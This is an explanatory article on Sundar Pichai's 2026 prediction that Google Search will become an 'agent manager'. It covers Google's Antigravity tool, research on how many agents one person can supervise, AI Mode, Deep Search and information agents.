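# Sundar Pichai's prediction that Google Search will become an agent manager

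## What Pichai said and what he meant by it

On 7 April 2026 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, predicted that Google Search would become "an agent manager". He said people would use it to complete tasks as well as to find information, and would have many tasks under way at once. He was speaking on episode 31 of the podcast Cheeky Pint, *The history and future of AI at Google, with Sundar Pichai*. John Collison, who co-founded the payments company Stripe and interviews business leaders on the podcast, questioned him alongside the investor Elad Gil. They spent roughly four minutes of the 72-minute or so conversation on the future of Search.

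### Google Search and its AI features

Ordinary Google Search takes a short query and returns a ranked list of links to web pages. To book a hotel, for example, the user has to open the pages, compare hotels, fill in the form and pay.

Google has added two AI features to Search. AI Overviews are AI-written summaries shown above the links on a results page. Google launched them in May 2024, and by February 2026 they appeared on roughly 48% of the queries that the marketing-software company BrightEdge tracked, according to I Love SEO's *Search as agent manager* (2026), an essay by the search consultant Gianluca Fiorelli. In AI Mode, one of Google's Gemini models writes an answer from web results, and the user can ask follow-up questions. Google first offered it as an experiment in March 2025, according to the online advertising trade publication PPC Land. For a complicated question, AI Mode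 splits the question into many smaller searches, runs them in parallel and combines the results into one answer, a technique called query fan-out. In November, Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, described AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional Search as turning into a single product.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as web search, rather than only answering a question. A thread is one such task in progress, with its own instructions, history and results. An agent manager is a program that lets one person start, watch and direct several agents at once. Pichai didn't define these terms on the podcast, where he was talking to two people who use such tools every day.

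### The four minutes on Search

Gil raised the subject about eight minutes in, according to Cheeky Pint's transcript. He described a future in which everybody has a personal agent that plans a trip for them, whereas today people type questions about trips into a search box. He suggested that Search might then be a channel for distributing other products, a product in its own right, or one of many ways people deal with the world.

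Pichai picked none of the three. He said that Search had absorbed every earlier change in technology and could do more after each one. When mobile phones arrived, for example, he said Search had to adapt to people who came out of a New York subway station and wanted to get somewhere rather than find web pages. He predicted that many queries that today only seek information "will be agentic in Search", and added, "You'll have many threads running."

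Gil asked whether Search would exist in ten years. Pichai answered that it keeps evolving and would be "an agent manager in which you're doing a lot of things". He compared it with Antigravity, Google's programming tool in which users direct several coding agents. He said he uses Antigravity with "a bunch of agents doing stuff" and could see Search doing "versions of those things".

Collison asked whether Search would survive as a product that takes a one-line prompt and returns a ranked list of results. Pichai said this definition no longer fit. People were already running deep research queries in AI Mode, for which the system does many searches and writes up the findings at length, and users had adapted to that. He expected them to move on to "long-running tasks", which could be asynchronous, so that the user could start a task, do something else and come back for the result.

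Gil tried once more, with an analogy from biology. Life began as single cells and became complex, so perhaps the search box would disappear too, and the future interface would simply be an agent. Pichai declined to forecast. He said devices would change, as would the ways people give them instructions and receive results, but "you can paralyze yourself thinking 10 years ahead". He preferred to plan one year ahead, because AI models would be dramatically different by then. Finally, he rejected the idea that one product's gain must be another's loss, saying YouTube had done well alongside TikTok and Instagram. He said Google would keep both Search and Gemini, its separate AI assistant.

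Pichai used the words "agent manager" in reply to a question about the next ten years, and a minute later he said that he did not find ten-year forecasts useful. So he predicted the direction of Search without giving a date. He also qualified the prediction in ways the headlines left out. He spoke of "a lot of" queries, so many searches could stay as they are, and he expected Search to do "versions of" what Antigravity does, without promising that it would do the same thing.

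The phrase "agent manager" is also ambiguous. It could mean that Search does the managing. A person states a goal, and Search picks the agents and assigns the work. Or it could mean that the person manages the agents and uses Search to do it. Pichai's wording favours the second meaning. He spoke of a manager "in which you're doing" things, and he used "agent manager" twice more in the interview, both times about programmers. He first described handing over a complex coding task and watching the system finish it, without the programmer ever opening the code editor. He also described engineers at Google who now live "in an agent manager world", working all day in Antigravity, which Google's staff know as Jet Ski. Google had given the tool to the Search team the week before.

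That last detail only weakly supports Fiorelli's view that Google is rebuilding the public version of Search along the lines of its internal agent tools. The people who build Search had received a new tool for writing software, and a team can write any kind of product with it. Search Engine Journal's *What Pichai's Interview Reveals About Google's Search Direction* (2026) contains a similar mistake. It concludes that Pichai was using search to complete tasks, when he had actually mentioned asking the internal version of Antigravity for the five best and five worst things that people were saying about a new launch. The prediction leaves open whether Search can offer the public something like that experience.

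### Persistent tasks for consumers

Nearly fifty minutes later, Collison returned to the subject with a product request. OpenClaw, an agent program that had spread quickly among enthusiasts in the preceding weeks, lets ordinary users set up persistent tasks. Collison's example was gathering the news that interests him and sending it to him every morning. He said none of the mainstream AI apps allowed this and asked whether it was coming.

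In his reply, Pichai gave his clearest statement of what was still missing. Google wanted to let people run persistent, long-running tasks "in a reliable, secure way", and for that, he said, "you have to think through things like identity, access, et cetera". Identity here means establishing whom an agent acts for, and access means deciding which accounts and data it may use. He called this the agentic future, and spoke tentatively of bringing it to consumers, as a frontier that Google was "looking at".

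Pichai said such a product would have a full coding model, an AI model that can write and run programs, beneath the consumer's screen. The model would have a harness, which is software that gives it tools and keeps it on task, and skills, which are stored instructions for particular kinds of work. The whole system would have to keep running securely, partly on the user's device and partly in Google's data centres. Pichai said the pieces were coming together, but he guessed that only about 0.1% of the world was living this way, mostly developers who build things for themselves.

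Permissions came up again near the end, when Collison asked why companies use so little of what AI models can already do. Pichai said identity and access controls were "real hard problems" inside Google too, and he also mentioned the consequences of mistakes in services that people depend on. He was talking about office work, but an agent that reads somebody's email has the same permission problem as one that reads a company's sales records, and in April 2026 Google had not finished solving it for its own employees.

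Pichai was describing his own product to a host whose company, Stripe, has Google as an investor. He cited that investment as a good use of Google's capital. Collison introduced the gloomy view of Google's prospects that had prevailed a year earlier as something people now knew to be silly. Neither interviewer asked what would happen to the websites whose pages Search draws on, an omission that I Love SEO also notes. None of this makes the forecast false. Pichai runs the company and can order the agent manager built, so his words are fairly good evidence of what Google intends, but much weaker evidence that people will want to run several agents from a search page or that the agents will be reliable enough to be worth using.

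### Two errors in the coverage

John Collison hosted the episode with Gil, but Search Engine Journal's account of the interview named the interviewer as "Stripe CEO Patrick Collison", who is John's brother.

The more consequential error is to apply the year 2027 to the prediction about Search, which did not come up when Pichai discussed that year. Towards the end of the conversation, John Collison noted that companies revise their financial forecasts several times a year, and asked in which quarter Google would produce its first forecast with no human involved. Pichai expected 2027 to be "an important inflection point for certain things". He thought staff might check the automated forecast in the conventional way for a while before switching over. Collison took this to apply to office work outside engineering in general, and Pichai did not object.

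Several writers nonetheless treated 2027 as a date for Search or for AI agents in general. Search Engine Journal accurately reported the question about forecasting, but then told search professionals that they had until 2027 to prepare. Fiorelli wrote that consumer agents would be broadly deployed in 2027. Marie Haynes, a consultant who writes about Google Search, took the remark to mean that AI agents in general would improve dramatically that year. PPC Land applied it only to financial forecasting and similar business functions, which is what the transcript supports. An automated budget forecast inside Google and a public search page that runs errands are different products with different obstacles, so progress on the forecast is weak evidence of when the search page will arrive.

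A smaller discrepancy changed the meaning of the subway example. In Search Engine Journal's *Google’s CEO Predicts Search Will Become An AI Agent Manager*, Roger Montti quoted Pichai as saying that the person leaving the station is looking for web pages, then wondered whether Google would still show that person any. In the podcast's transcript, Pichai says "you aren't looking for web pages", which is the only version that fits the rest of his sentence.

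### Earlier forecasts and first reactions

Pichai had been predicting large changes to Search for years. In April 2023 he said that it would evolve substantially over the next decade. Search Engine Land's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai* (2024) reported that he went further at the *New York Times* DealBook Summit in December 2024, saying that Search would "change profoundly" in 2025 and handle more complex questions than ever, and that people would be surprised even early in the year. Sherin Shibu reported in *Entrepreneur* that at the same event Pichai also expected AI models to get better at carrying out actions reliably over the next few years, a prediction that bears more directly on agents.

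The forecast for 2025 held up reasonably well, though "change profoundly" is vague enough that many outcomes would have satisfied it. Google introduced AI Mode as an experiment that March. By Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), on 29 October, Google had extended it to 40 languages, it had more than 75 million daily users, and its queries in the United States had doubled over the quarter. Pichai told investors on that call that AI was driving "an expansionary moment for Search", meaning that people were searching more, and he used the word "expansionary" again with Gil and Collison five months later.

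Search Engine Journal describes a steady escalation in these statements from the abstract to the concrete. Pichai's wording did become more concrete. In 2024 he promised better answers to harder questions, and in 2026 he named a type of product and pointed to a working example. But he became vaguer about timing. He had given a year for his 2024 forecast, so anyone could check it twelve months later.

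He has kept to the idea since. After Google's developer conference in May 2026 he called agents "the next evolution of the web", as Search Engine Land reported, although AI Mode had still not become the default form of Search. *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Views Search Absorbed Into Agentic Layer* (Montti, 2026) reports that in October he described the future of Search as an agentic layer that unifies Search with Google's other AI experiences.

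The people who responded first in April were mostly specialists in search-engine optimisation (SEO), the work of making websites rank well in Google's results. Their living depends on Google Search, so they read Pichai attentively but were not especially detached. Goodwin, in *Sundar Pichai sees Google Search evolving into an ‘agent manager’*, summed up the change as a move from retrieving information to executing tasks. Haynes understood Pichai to mean that long-running tasks would soon be the norm. A post signed "GG", Search Engine Roundtable's *Jarvis Approaching* (2026), likened the idea to Jarvis, the AI assistant in the *Iron Man* films, and described an agent that would know a person's whereabouts, health history and tastes and use them to book appointments. The writer admired the prospect and added that people would be placing a great deal of trust in such an agent. But the post conflates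 a single assistant that knows everything about its owner with what Pichai had described, a person overseeing many separate pieces of work.

Others focused on what Pichai left out. Montti observed that in more than an hour, Pichai never mentioned websites and mentioned web pages only in passing. Montti took him to mean that Search would become a layer between the user and the agents, with the web reduced to data for the agents to use. Fiorelli went further and treated the silence about publishers as deliberate strategy. That is hard to establish from this interview, because nobody asked Pichai about publishers. But the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin had earlier pressed him at the DealBook Summit on what Google owes the people who write the material it uses, and Pichai answered in general terms about fair use, licensing deals and a possible future marketplace.

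Search Engine Journal's *Search And Agents Are One Product. You Only Need One Playbook* (2026) takes a calmer view, accepting that queries are becoming agentic but arguing that what Google requires of a website has not changed. The outlet's earlier article described a more demanding situation, in which someone asks Search to find a plumber, check the reviews, confirm that the plumber is free on Saturday morning and book the visit, and only businesses whose details an agent can read and act on have a chance of getting the job. Some of these steps, such as booking the visit, fall under Pichai's phrase "completing tasks" but not under his phrase about information-seeking queries. An agent could find the plumber and read the reviews but still leave the customer to make the phone call.

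### Four parts that can be tested

The prediction as a whole is too vague to be right or wrong, but Pichai's statements in the interview contain four claims about what a person will be able to do in Search. Google could deliver any one of them without the others.

1. Several tasks at once. This is the claim in "many threads running". It comes true if a user can start a second task while the first is still in progress, and each keeps its own instructions and results. Query fan-out does not count, since all its parallel searches serve a single question.

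2. Tasks that run while the user is away. Pichai spoke of long-running, asynchronous and persistent tasks, which covers anything from a research report that takes some minutes to Collison's news round-up every morning. The test is whether Search goes on working after the user has closed the page, and then delivers the result.

3. Tasks completed and not only researched. A list of restaurants with free tables is research, and a reserved table is a completed task. Between the two lies the agent that fills in every detail and leaves the last click to the user, which fulfils the claim in part.

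4. One place to manage them. This is what the word "manager" adds, and what the comparison with Antigravity implies: a screen within Search on which a person can see all the tasks in progress, correct one and stop another. If Google spread its agents over several products with no such screen, people might get a great deal done with them, but Search would not be the manager.

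## How one person directs several agents

When Pichai compared Search with Antigravity in April 2026, "Agent Manager" was already the name of a screen in that program. According to Google's help page *Agent Manager*, online by March, a programmer could use the screen to "oversee dozens of agents simultaneously" and could build software mostly by instructing agents instead of writing code. Google still labelled the screen a preview but expected it to become the main way users reach all their work. So before Pichai applied the phrase to Search, it had a fairly definite meaning inside Google, in which a person directs the agents.

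In May 2026 Google Cloud announced Antigravity 2.0, which made the manager screen a standalone desktop application for steering and coordinating coding agents. The original Antigravity was a code editor with the manager attached. The new application has no code editor, according to Copes (2026) in *The complete guide to Google Antigravity*, an independent guide updated on 1 December for version 2.35.1. Google still offers the editor separately.

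### From a request to a finished piece of work

A user first chooses a project, which consists of one or more folders and rules about what an agent may do there. The user then opens a conversation in the project and types a request in ordinary language. Google calls this conversation a thread in its tutorial, which matches Pichai's use of the word. In the tutorial's example, the user opens two threads in the same project and asks for general news in one and sports news in the other, both of which ordinary Search has handled for years.

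Antigravity runs a language model, either one of Google's Gemini models or, if the user prefers, Anthropic's Claude, in a loop with tools for editing files, running commands, searching the web and operating a browser. Copes's example is a small web page that calculates a runner's pace from a distance and finishing time. The agent reads the project folder, decides on the steps, writes the files, runs its checks and opens the page in a browser to see whether it works. If something fails, it tries again. The user reviews the changes at the end and has to step in earlier only if the agent needs an answer or permission.

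For a larger job, the user can type the command /plan before the request. The agent then writes an implementation plan describing the technical changes it intends to make. The user can read it, comment on it and click a button to proceed. Correcting a plan takes far less effort than correcting finished work, so reviewing the plan is probably the best use of a supervisor's time. According to Agentpedia's *Antigravity Auto Mode & Auto-Accept*, the user can choose to review every plan, only those the agent considers worth reviewing, or none. The second setting reduces the user's supervision because the agent decides which plans the user sees.

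When the work is done, the agent returns what Google calls artifacts, including task lists, screenshots from before and after a change, browser recordings, and a walkthrough that summarises what the agent did and how to test it. The user also gets a diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code. In its launch post for Antigravity, Google argued that delegating requires trust and that reading a raw log of an agent's actions is tedious.

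Google's tutorial goes further and presents the artifact as proof that the agent has fixed the bug, which is too strong a claim. A screenshot shows only that a page looked right at one moment, and the agent wrote the walkthrough itself. A programmer who reads only the artifacts saves time by relying on the agent's account of its own work.

### The manager screen

A sidebar on the screen lists the projects, with each project's conversations underneath, and the user clicks from one to another. The buttons above the list are for starting a conversation and for Automations, which are tasks that run on demand or on a schedule, such as every Monday at nine o'clock. A panel on the other side shows the artifacts from the open conversation.

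Google's changes in autumn 2026 suggest what becomes difficult as the list grows. In October, according to Releasebot's *Antigravity Updates & Release Notes*, Google added a search through the contents of conversations, then sorting and filtering, then a settings page for notification sounds. It also folded an agent's file edits and commands into a single expandable row and added a navigator for moving around long conversations. These changes help a person find the right thread, notice that it needs attention and remember what it was about, but they don't improve the agents' own work.

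Antigravity runs work in parallel on two levels. A user can keep several conversations going, and within each one the agent can start subagents that each take on part of the task. Google's *Boost deep reasoning (/boost)* also describes a command that sets several agents to work on one hard bug or algorithm. Subagents get more work done at once without giving the person more threads to follow, as long as the main agent collects and checks their results. Query fan-out in AI Mode resembles the use of subagents, while Pichai's "many threads" correspond to the separate conversations.

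Until recently, Antigravity's agents ran on the user's machine, although the model ran in a data centre. In early November Google rolled out remote agents, which run whole conversations in the cloud, according to Releasebot. That brings Antigravity closer to what a consumer service would need, since few people will leave a laptop open all night while an agent looks for a hotel.

### When the agent asks for approval

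An agent that can run commands on a computer can also delete files on it. Antigravity therefore has four permission levels, according to Agentpedia. Several use a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits the damage a command can do.

| Setting | Commands | Files the agent may use | Connected tools and the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request Review | Asks every time | Project folders | Asks |
| Default | Runs them in a sandbox, asks before leaving it | Project and temporary folders | Asks |
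| Auto (preview) | Runs them in a sandbox, with an automatic check on any outside it | Project and temporary folders | Asks |
| Turbo | Runs them without asking | The whole disk | Does not ask |

Companies have their own controls. According to Google Cloud's *Configure AI developer tools settings*, agents in a company's account run commands without asking and without a sandbox unless an administrator changes this, but by default they cannot use the browser or open files outside their folders. Google Cloud lists the file restriction elsewhere as a known fault, because the intended default was to ask the user.

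These settings determine how many agents a person can run and how safe each one is. Someone who must approve every command cannot leave an agent alone for long, however capable it is. Turbo removes these approval requests, which also gives the user fewer chances to catch mistakes.

### Jet Ski inside Google

Pichai said on Cheeky Pint that Antigravity, which Google's staff call Jet Ski, was spreading in concentric circles. The AI laboratory Google DeepMind and some groups of software engineers had changed how they worked the most, and his task for 2026 was to extend the change to others, most recently the Search team. He said that Google could not have moved much sooner because the technology kept breaking, and that changing people's habits was a hard part of the job in a large organisation. As an example, he said the engineers who keep Google's services running were finding parts of their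 work they could automate.

Seven months later, on 9 November, Google reported that tens of thousands of its employees outside software engineering, in departments such as sales, finance and legal, relied on Antigravity every week. In the same post, Google introduced a layout for what it calls knowledge work. The layout hides the command window and the code comparisons, but, as Copes notes, the agent and the models are the same.

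This figure comes from Google and describes its own product, and an employee who gives one task to one agent each week would count towards it. It is still better evidence about Search than programmers' habits, because people who write sales presentations are more like the public that uses Search, and Google has already had to decide which parts of a programmer's screen they don't need.

### How many threads a person can supervise

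Google's help page spoke of dozens of agents. Research on robots offers a way of checking such a number. In the early 2000s Michael Goodrich, Dan Olsen, Jacob Crandall and colleagues at Brigham Young University studied how many robots one operator could control, and they built their estimate from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot goes on performing acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to spend on it before it can be left again. The estimate is:

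number of agents = neglect time / interaction time + 1

They called the result "fan-out", which is unrelated to query fan-out in Search. While one agent works alone, the operator can attend to others. Dividing the neglect time by the interaction time gives the number of other agents the operator can attend to in that period, and adding one counts the agent working alone.

Suppose that an agent can work usefully alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention. The estimate is that one person can direct 12 / 3 + 1 = 5 agents. The person attends to each agent in turn, finishing with the first at minute 3 and the fifth at minute 15. By then the first agent has been alone for 12 minutes and needs attention again. If the agents can work alone for only 6 minutes, the estimate drops to 6 / 3 + 1 = 3.

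The estimate depends only on the ratio of neglect time to interaction time, so a better screen can add as much capacity as a better model. Doubling the neglect time to 24 minutes raises the estimate from five agents to nine, and so does halving the interaction time to 90 seconds. This is the practical reason to use artifacts, provided they are accurate and a person can judge them quickly.

Five is the maximum, however, because the example assumes that the person is busy for all 15 minutes, never loses track of anything, and has agents that need help one at a time. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell examined what happens without these assumptions in a 2008 paper on operators who each control several unmanned aircraft. They found that an aircraft may have to wait because its operator needs time to recall what it was doing, is helping another aircraft, or hasn't noticed that it needs help.

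When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting time in their model, the number of aircraft it predicted one person could handle fell by as much as 67%, mostly because the operator hadn't noticed that aircraft needed attention. The number fell by 36% even in a highly automated system where the operator stepped in only for exceptions. In the worked example, if waiting adds 3 minutes to each 3-minute visit, the estimate falls from 5 agents to 12 / 6 + 1 = 3. Notification sounds in Antigravity should help people notice when agents need them, and tidier threads should help people remember where they were. But agents will still have to wait their turn, because one person can read only one thing at a time.

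Applying this to Search is an extrapolation, and in some respects a doubtful one. An aircraft that waits too long may miss its target, but a finished hotel comparison can usually wait until the evening, so a person could start twenty threads in Search without being able to supervise twenty at once. The formula also assumes that the operator does nothing but supervise. Someone planning a holiday might give the agents 3 minutes in every 15, which in the worked example is enough for one agent.

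The formula gives unrealistic estimates for very slow tasks. If a thread works alone for a day, or 1,440 minutes, and then needs 2 minutes of reading, the estimate is 1,440 / 2 + 1 = 721 threads, which would take all day and all night to read. A person willing to spend 10 minutes a day on such reports could follow five threads.

Better models should lengthen the neglect time, and they are already taking on longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models could succeed about half the time on new, harder tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That figure can't be used as the neglect time in the formula, because it measures how long a person would need, and the agent may take much less time. It also doesn't measure how long an agent can safely be left alone, which depends on what the agent could do wrong in the meantime and how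 soon somebody would find out. Longer tasks may also need longer checks, since reviewing three days of expert work takes more than the 3 minutes in the example.

### What happens to people who try it

Studies of people working with AI agents suggest that the limit is real but do not quantify it. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months of 2025 studying a US technology company of about 200 people. They observed staff two days a week, held more than 40 interviews, and published their results in *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026. Employees ran several agents in parallel and revived jobs they had long put off, because an agent could handle them in the background. They got more done and felt that they had a partner, but they also switched attention constantly, checked the AI's output often and accumulated open tasks. Because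 the study covered only one company and had no comparison group, it is better evidence of how the strain arises than of how common it is.

Julie Bedard, Matthew Kropp and colleagues, several of them from Boston Consulting Group, published a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers in the same magazine a month later. About 14% of those who used AI reported what the researchers called "brain fry", mental fatigue from using or overseeing more AI than they could keep up with. Those with brain fry also reported 39% more major errors. Workers whose AI tools needed a lot of oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue than those whose tools needed little. Self-rated productivity rose with the second and third AI tool and fell beyond that. The survey counted tools, and one tool can run many agents, so the peak at three is unrelated to the three agents in the worked example. A survey also can't show whether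 the oversight caused the fatigue or whether people in demanding jobs use more AI.

People are also poor judges of how AI affects their own output. In a 2025 experiment, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 experienced programmers. They took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown is poor evidence about current agents, but the misjudgement is a reason to be cautious about every self-rated figure in the survey. When METR tried to repeat the experiment, its records of time spent had become unreliable for programmers who ran several agents at once, because it is hard to divide time between tasks that are under way together.

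Usage records avoid some of these problems. In February 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping, although the longest stretches had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. New users let it act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of exchanges versus 5% for new users. Apparently they had switched from approving actions in advance to watching for trouble. This frees a supervisor for other threads, but the supervisor must be able to recognise trouble, which programmers learn from years of reading code.

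None of these studies varied the number of agents and counted the errors people missed. That experiment would show how well the robot formula fits AI agents. To apply to Search, it would have to use ordinary members of the public.

### Code can be tested, but a flat often can't

Much of the supervision in Antigravity happens before a person looks at the work. Programmers write tests, short programs that run a piece of software and compare the result with the right answer. Google Cloud lists writing tests and investigating failed ones among the uses of its coding agents. An agent that can test its own work can correct many of its mistakes without help, which lengthens the neglect time, and it leaves the person less to check, which shortens the interaction time. Programmers also keep earlier versions of their code, so they can usually undo a bad change. An agent that misunderstood the request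 may write tests based on the same misunderstanding, but few everyday tasks have safeguards as good as these.

An agent searching for a flat can compare the rent with a limit, count the bedrooms and work out the journey to the office. It cannot tell whether the bar downstairs is noisy on a Friday, whether the kitchen gets any sun, or whether the tenant will like the place. Similarly, an agent can confirm that a restaurant has a table for four at eight o'clock, but it can hardly confirm that the room suits a first dinner with the in-laws. A broken program often produces an error message, but a badly chosen flat looks like a well-chosen one in a list of results. The person then has to find the mistake by reading the listings, which is the work the agent was meant to save. Mistakes are also harder to undo than in programming, because another tenant may take the good flat while the agent pursues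 the wrong ones.

Some of Antigravity's design should carry over to Search easily. A user could keep each task in its own thread, see all of them in one list and get an alert when one needs an answer. The plan may be more valuable in Search than in programming. If an agent showed its criteria before it began, the user could strike out "near a park" and add "no ground floor", which would supply some of the tests that the task lacks. The best artifact would probably be a short comparison with a link to every listing and the date the agent checked it.

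The permission settings would need more rethinking. Three of Antigravity's four levels require the agent to ask before it uses the web, which would interrupt users too often in a product built to read web pages. In Search, it would be more natural for the agent to ask before it sends a message or spends money.

People may also not want agents to choose for them. Looking through flats is partly how they find out what they want, so a summary can't remove that interaction time. The number of threads a person can manage in Search will therefore depend at least as much on the task as on the screen. Somebody could have ten agents find the cheapest direct flight on ten different dates and compare the answers in a minute, but could spend a whole evening looking through a dozen flats from each of two agents.

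## Research and monitoring in the background

Research and monitoring suit agents that work alone, because the user has little to supervise until a result arrives. In Google Search, AI Mode answers a question while the user waits, and its Deep Search option takes several minutes to produce a longer report. An information agent keeps checking the web after the user leaves and sends an alert when something changes.

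### How AI Mode researches a question

Google explains query fan-out to website owners with the example of somebody who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The Gemini model writes related searches about weedkillers, removing weeds without them, and preventing new weeds, and AI Mode runs these searches at the same time. A person could type the same searches one after another, so fan-out mostly saves time, though it occasionally includes a search the person wouldn't have thought of.

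The ranking systems behind ordinary Search then retrieve pages from Google's index, its database of the web. Gemini writes an answer from the relevant information in those pages, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation or grounding. This makes the answer depend less on what the model learned in training, which may be out of date. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, an earlier version of the guide, the models keep finding supporting pages while they write. A link may therefore lead to a page the model found after it began its answer.

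In May 2026 Google announced that it would put more of an answer's links near the text they support, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search*. Google explains on its help page that AI Mode may show a set of links instead of an answer if its systems aren't confident enough in the answer.

Google has not disclosed how many searches a typical question sets off. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Nick Fox, who heads knowledge and information at Google, put the number at tens, hundreds or even thousands for a single request. Search Engine Journal cites unconfirmed outside estimates of 8 to 12 for a typical prompt. Both could be right if most questions are simple and a few need far more searches.

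People also dispute which pages Gemini reads. According to Rijo, experiments that the agency DEJAN published in May 2025 suggested that AI Mode uses FastSearch, an internal Google system that is faster than full Search but returns lower-quality results. Google has not confirmed this. If DEJAN is right, the pages used for an AI answer may be somewhat worse than those at the top of an ordinary results page.

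For some topics, the links lead to a very narrow range of sites. Barry Schwartz, who edits Search Engine Roundtable, spent a weekend asking AI Mode for flight information. In *Google AI Mode Only Shows Links To Google Flights*, Schwartz (2026) reported in November that every link in the answers led to Google Flights, Google's own flight-comparison service. This was one person's informal test, but anyone who got those answers and wanted to compare them with an airline's own website would have had to find it themselves.

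### Deep Search

Deep Search is AI Mode's version of the deep research that Pichai mentioned to Collison. According to Google's May 2025 announcement, *AI in Search*, Deep Search uses the same fan-out on a larger scale and can run hundreds of searches for one report.

The user selects Deep Search and types a question. Deep Search replies with clarifying questions, which the user can answer or skip before pressing "Start". A report usually takes about 5 minutes, according to Google's *Use Deep Search in AI Mode for in-depth research*, and complex ones take longer. The user can start another search while waiting, and AI Mode keeps past reports in the user's history. As of May 2026, Google offered Deep Search only as an experiment, in English, to adults in the United States who paid for its AI Pro or AI Ultra plan.

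Waiting time and clarifying questions distinguish Deep Search from an ordinary question more clearly than the number of searches does, because Fox's upper figure for an ordinary question is higher than the hundreds of searches Google advertises for Deep Search. The clarifying questions serve part of the purpose of an implementation plan in Antigravity. Someone comparing heat pumps can say at the start that the house has no garden, rather than learn at the end of a long report that the recommended model needs one.

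People may have more trouble finding time to read agents' reports than waiting for them. Suppose a report takes 5 minutes to produce and 10 minutes to read. The formula from the robot studies gives 5 / 10 + 1 = 1.5 agents, so a person who reads every report properly can't keep even two agents busy.

### What an information agent does

Users create an information agent by including "keep me updated on" or "alert me when" in a request to AI Mode (Li, 2026, *Google AI Mode starts rolling out Search agents*). In one of Google's examples, a person looking for a flat lists their requirements and gets a notification when a new listing meets them. In another, a sneaker fan asks to be told whenever a favourite athlete announces a shoe.

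The agent has to turn that request into something it can check. According to Google's account, as reported by the Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026), the agent breaks the question into parts and makes a plan. It then decides what should count as a change and which tools it needs. When it finds a change, it sends an update with links to the web.

It can be hard to decide what counts as a change. Suppose the user wants a two-bedroom flat with outdoor space for under £1,500 a month. A friend helping with the search would probably mention that a flat the user had already seen had dropped from £1,550 to £1,490. The friend would probably ignore a second agency's advert for a flat that the first agency listed last week, and ask whether a balcony just deep enough for a chair counts as outdoor space. In Google's account, the agent makes these decisions itself, without a step like Antigravity's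 plan review where the user can correct its criteria first.

Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) lists blogs, news sites and social posts among the sources that the agents check, along with Google's own current data on finance, shopping and sport. When Google opened the feature to everybody in September, Robby Stein, vice president of product for Google Search, also named forums and the Shopping Graph, Google's database of more than 60 billion product listings.

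Some of these sources are much easier for an agent to use than others. The Shopping Graph lists prices, so an agent watching for a discount on a pair of boots only has to compare two numbers. An agent that finds a post claiming a restaurant is about to open has to work out whether the post is a rumour, a joke or a year old.

Alerts arrive through the Google app, for example on the user's phone. Google describes the alert as a synthesised update "with the ability to take action", so someone who learns that a pair of boots is back in stock can then buy them. Booking and buying need further permissions and raise separate problems.

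Google has been less exact about how often an agent will check for updates. Stein has said that Search will "continuously check" and that updates arrive "the moment new info is available". Li compares this with two features of the Gemini app: scheduled actions, which run at most once a day, and Gemini Spark, Google's separate personal agent, which can run every 15 minutes. Li concludes that, in theory, the advantage of a Search agent is that it isn't tied to a fixed interval. But "continuously" doesn't commit Google to any specific frequency, and frequent checks cost Google money. The interval matters a great deal for a concert that sells out in ten minutes, but someone following a planning dispute would hardly notice a day's delay.

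### From announcement to general release

Google announced information agents at I/O, its annual developer conference, on 19 May 2026, six weeks after Pichai's interview. Stein wrote that people would be able to create, customise and manage several AI agents in Search, which is close to Pichai's description. Google planned to release information agents that summer, first to AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers.

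Ultra subscribers got information agents on 12 June, in every language and market where AI Mode was available. Pro subscribers had to wait. Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands AI Mode With Information Agents* pointed out at the time that this departed from the plan. Ultra cost $99.99 or $199.99 a month, so the first group of users was small and probably unusual. Pro subscribers had the feature by late September. On 28 September Google began rolling it out to all users worldwide, as Schwartz (2026) reported that evening in *Google Rolls Out Monitoring Capabilities In AI Mode To All*.

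Google took a little over four months to go from an announcement to a free product. The release Stein announced lets ordinary users in every country with AI Mode set up a persistent task, which Collison had complained in April was missing from all the mainstream apps. It doesn't quite match his request, since he wanted a round-up of news every morning and an information agent writes when it finds something.

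By September, Stein was using plainer language, writing of "info monitoring capabilities" instead of an era of Search agents. He suggested everyday uses, such as tracking new restaurants nearby, holiday activities for children, and price drops. Search would also suggest monitoring tasks while people were searching. That should bring in many people who would never think of setting up an agent, and some of them will accept a suggestion and forget about it. If Google ever publishes the number of active agents, that figure will therefore be weak evidence of how many people want them.

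### The difference from Google Alerts

Google already had a free service that monitors the web, Google Alerts. It emails users when a chosen keyword appears on a new page but leaves them to judge whether the page contains any news, as AI Productivity's *Google's New Information Agents Monitor Topics and Alert You to Changes* (2026) explains. WrittenlyHub's *Google’s New AI Agents Now Monitor the Web for You 24/7* (2026) describes Google Alerts and the new agents as fundamentally different.

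Keyword alerts and information agents both wait for new material to appear and then tell the user, but an agent first assesses whether the material is relevant. A keyword alert for "two-bedroom flat Leeds" could bring up an article about rising rents in Leeds and miss an advertisement for a "2-bed apartment". An information agent should be able to recognise the apartment, apply the user's rent limit and discard the article. It can also combine several reports of the same event into one message.

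One advantage of keyword matching is that the user can see why it failed. If an alert on a footballer's name brings news of a dentist with the same name, the user can add the club to the search. An information agent may send no alert because nothing has happened, because it missed the news, or because it found the news but rated it unimportant, and the user cannot tell which.

### Keeping track of the agents

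Users can see their active agents in a side panel in AI Mode, according to Google's *Catch up on 12 major I/O 2026 moments* (2026). The panel resembles the conversation sidebar in Antigravity and is the closest thing in Search to a screen for managing agents.

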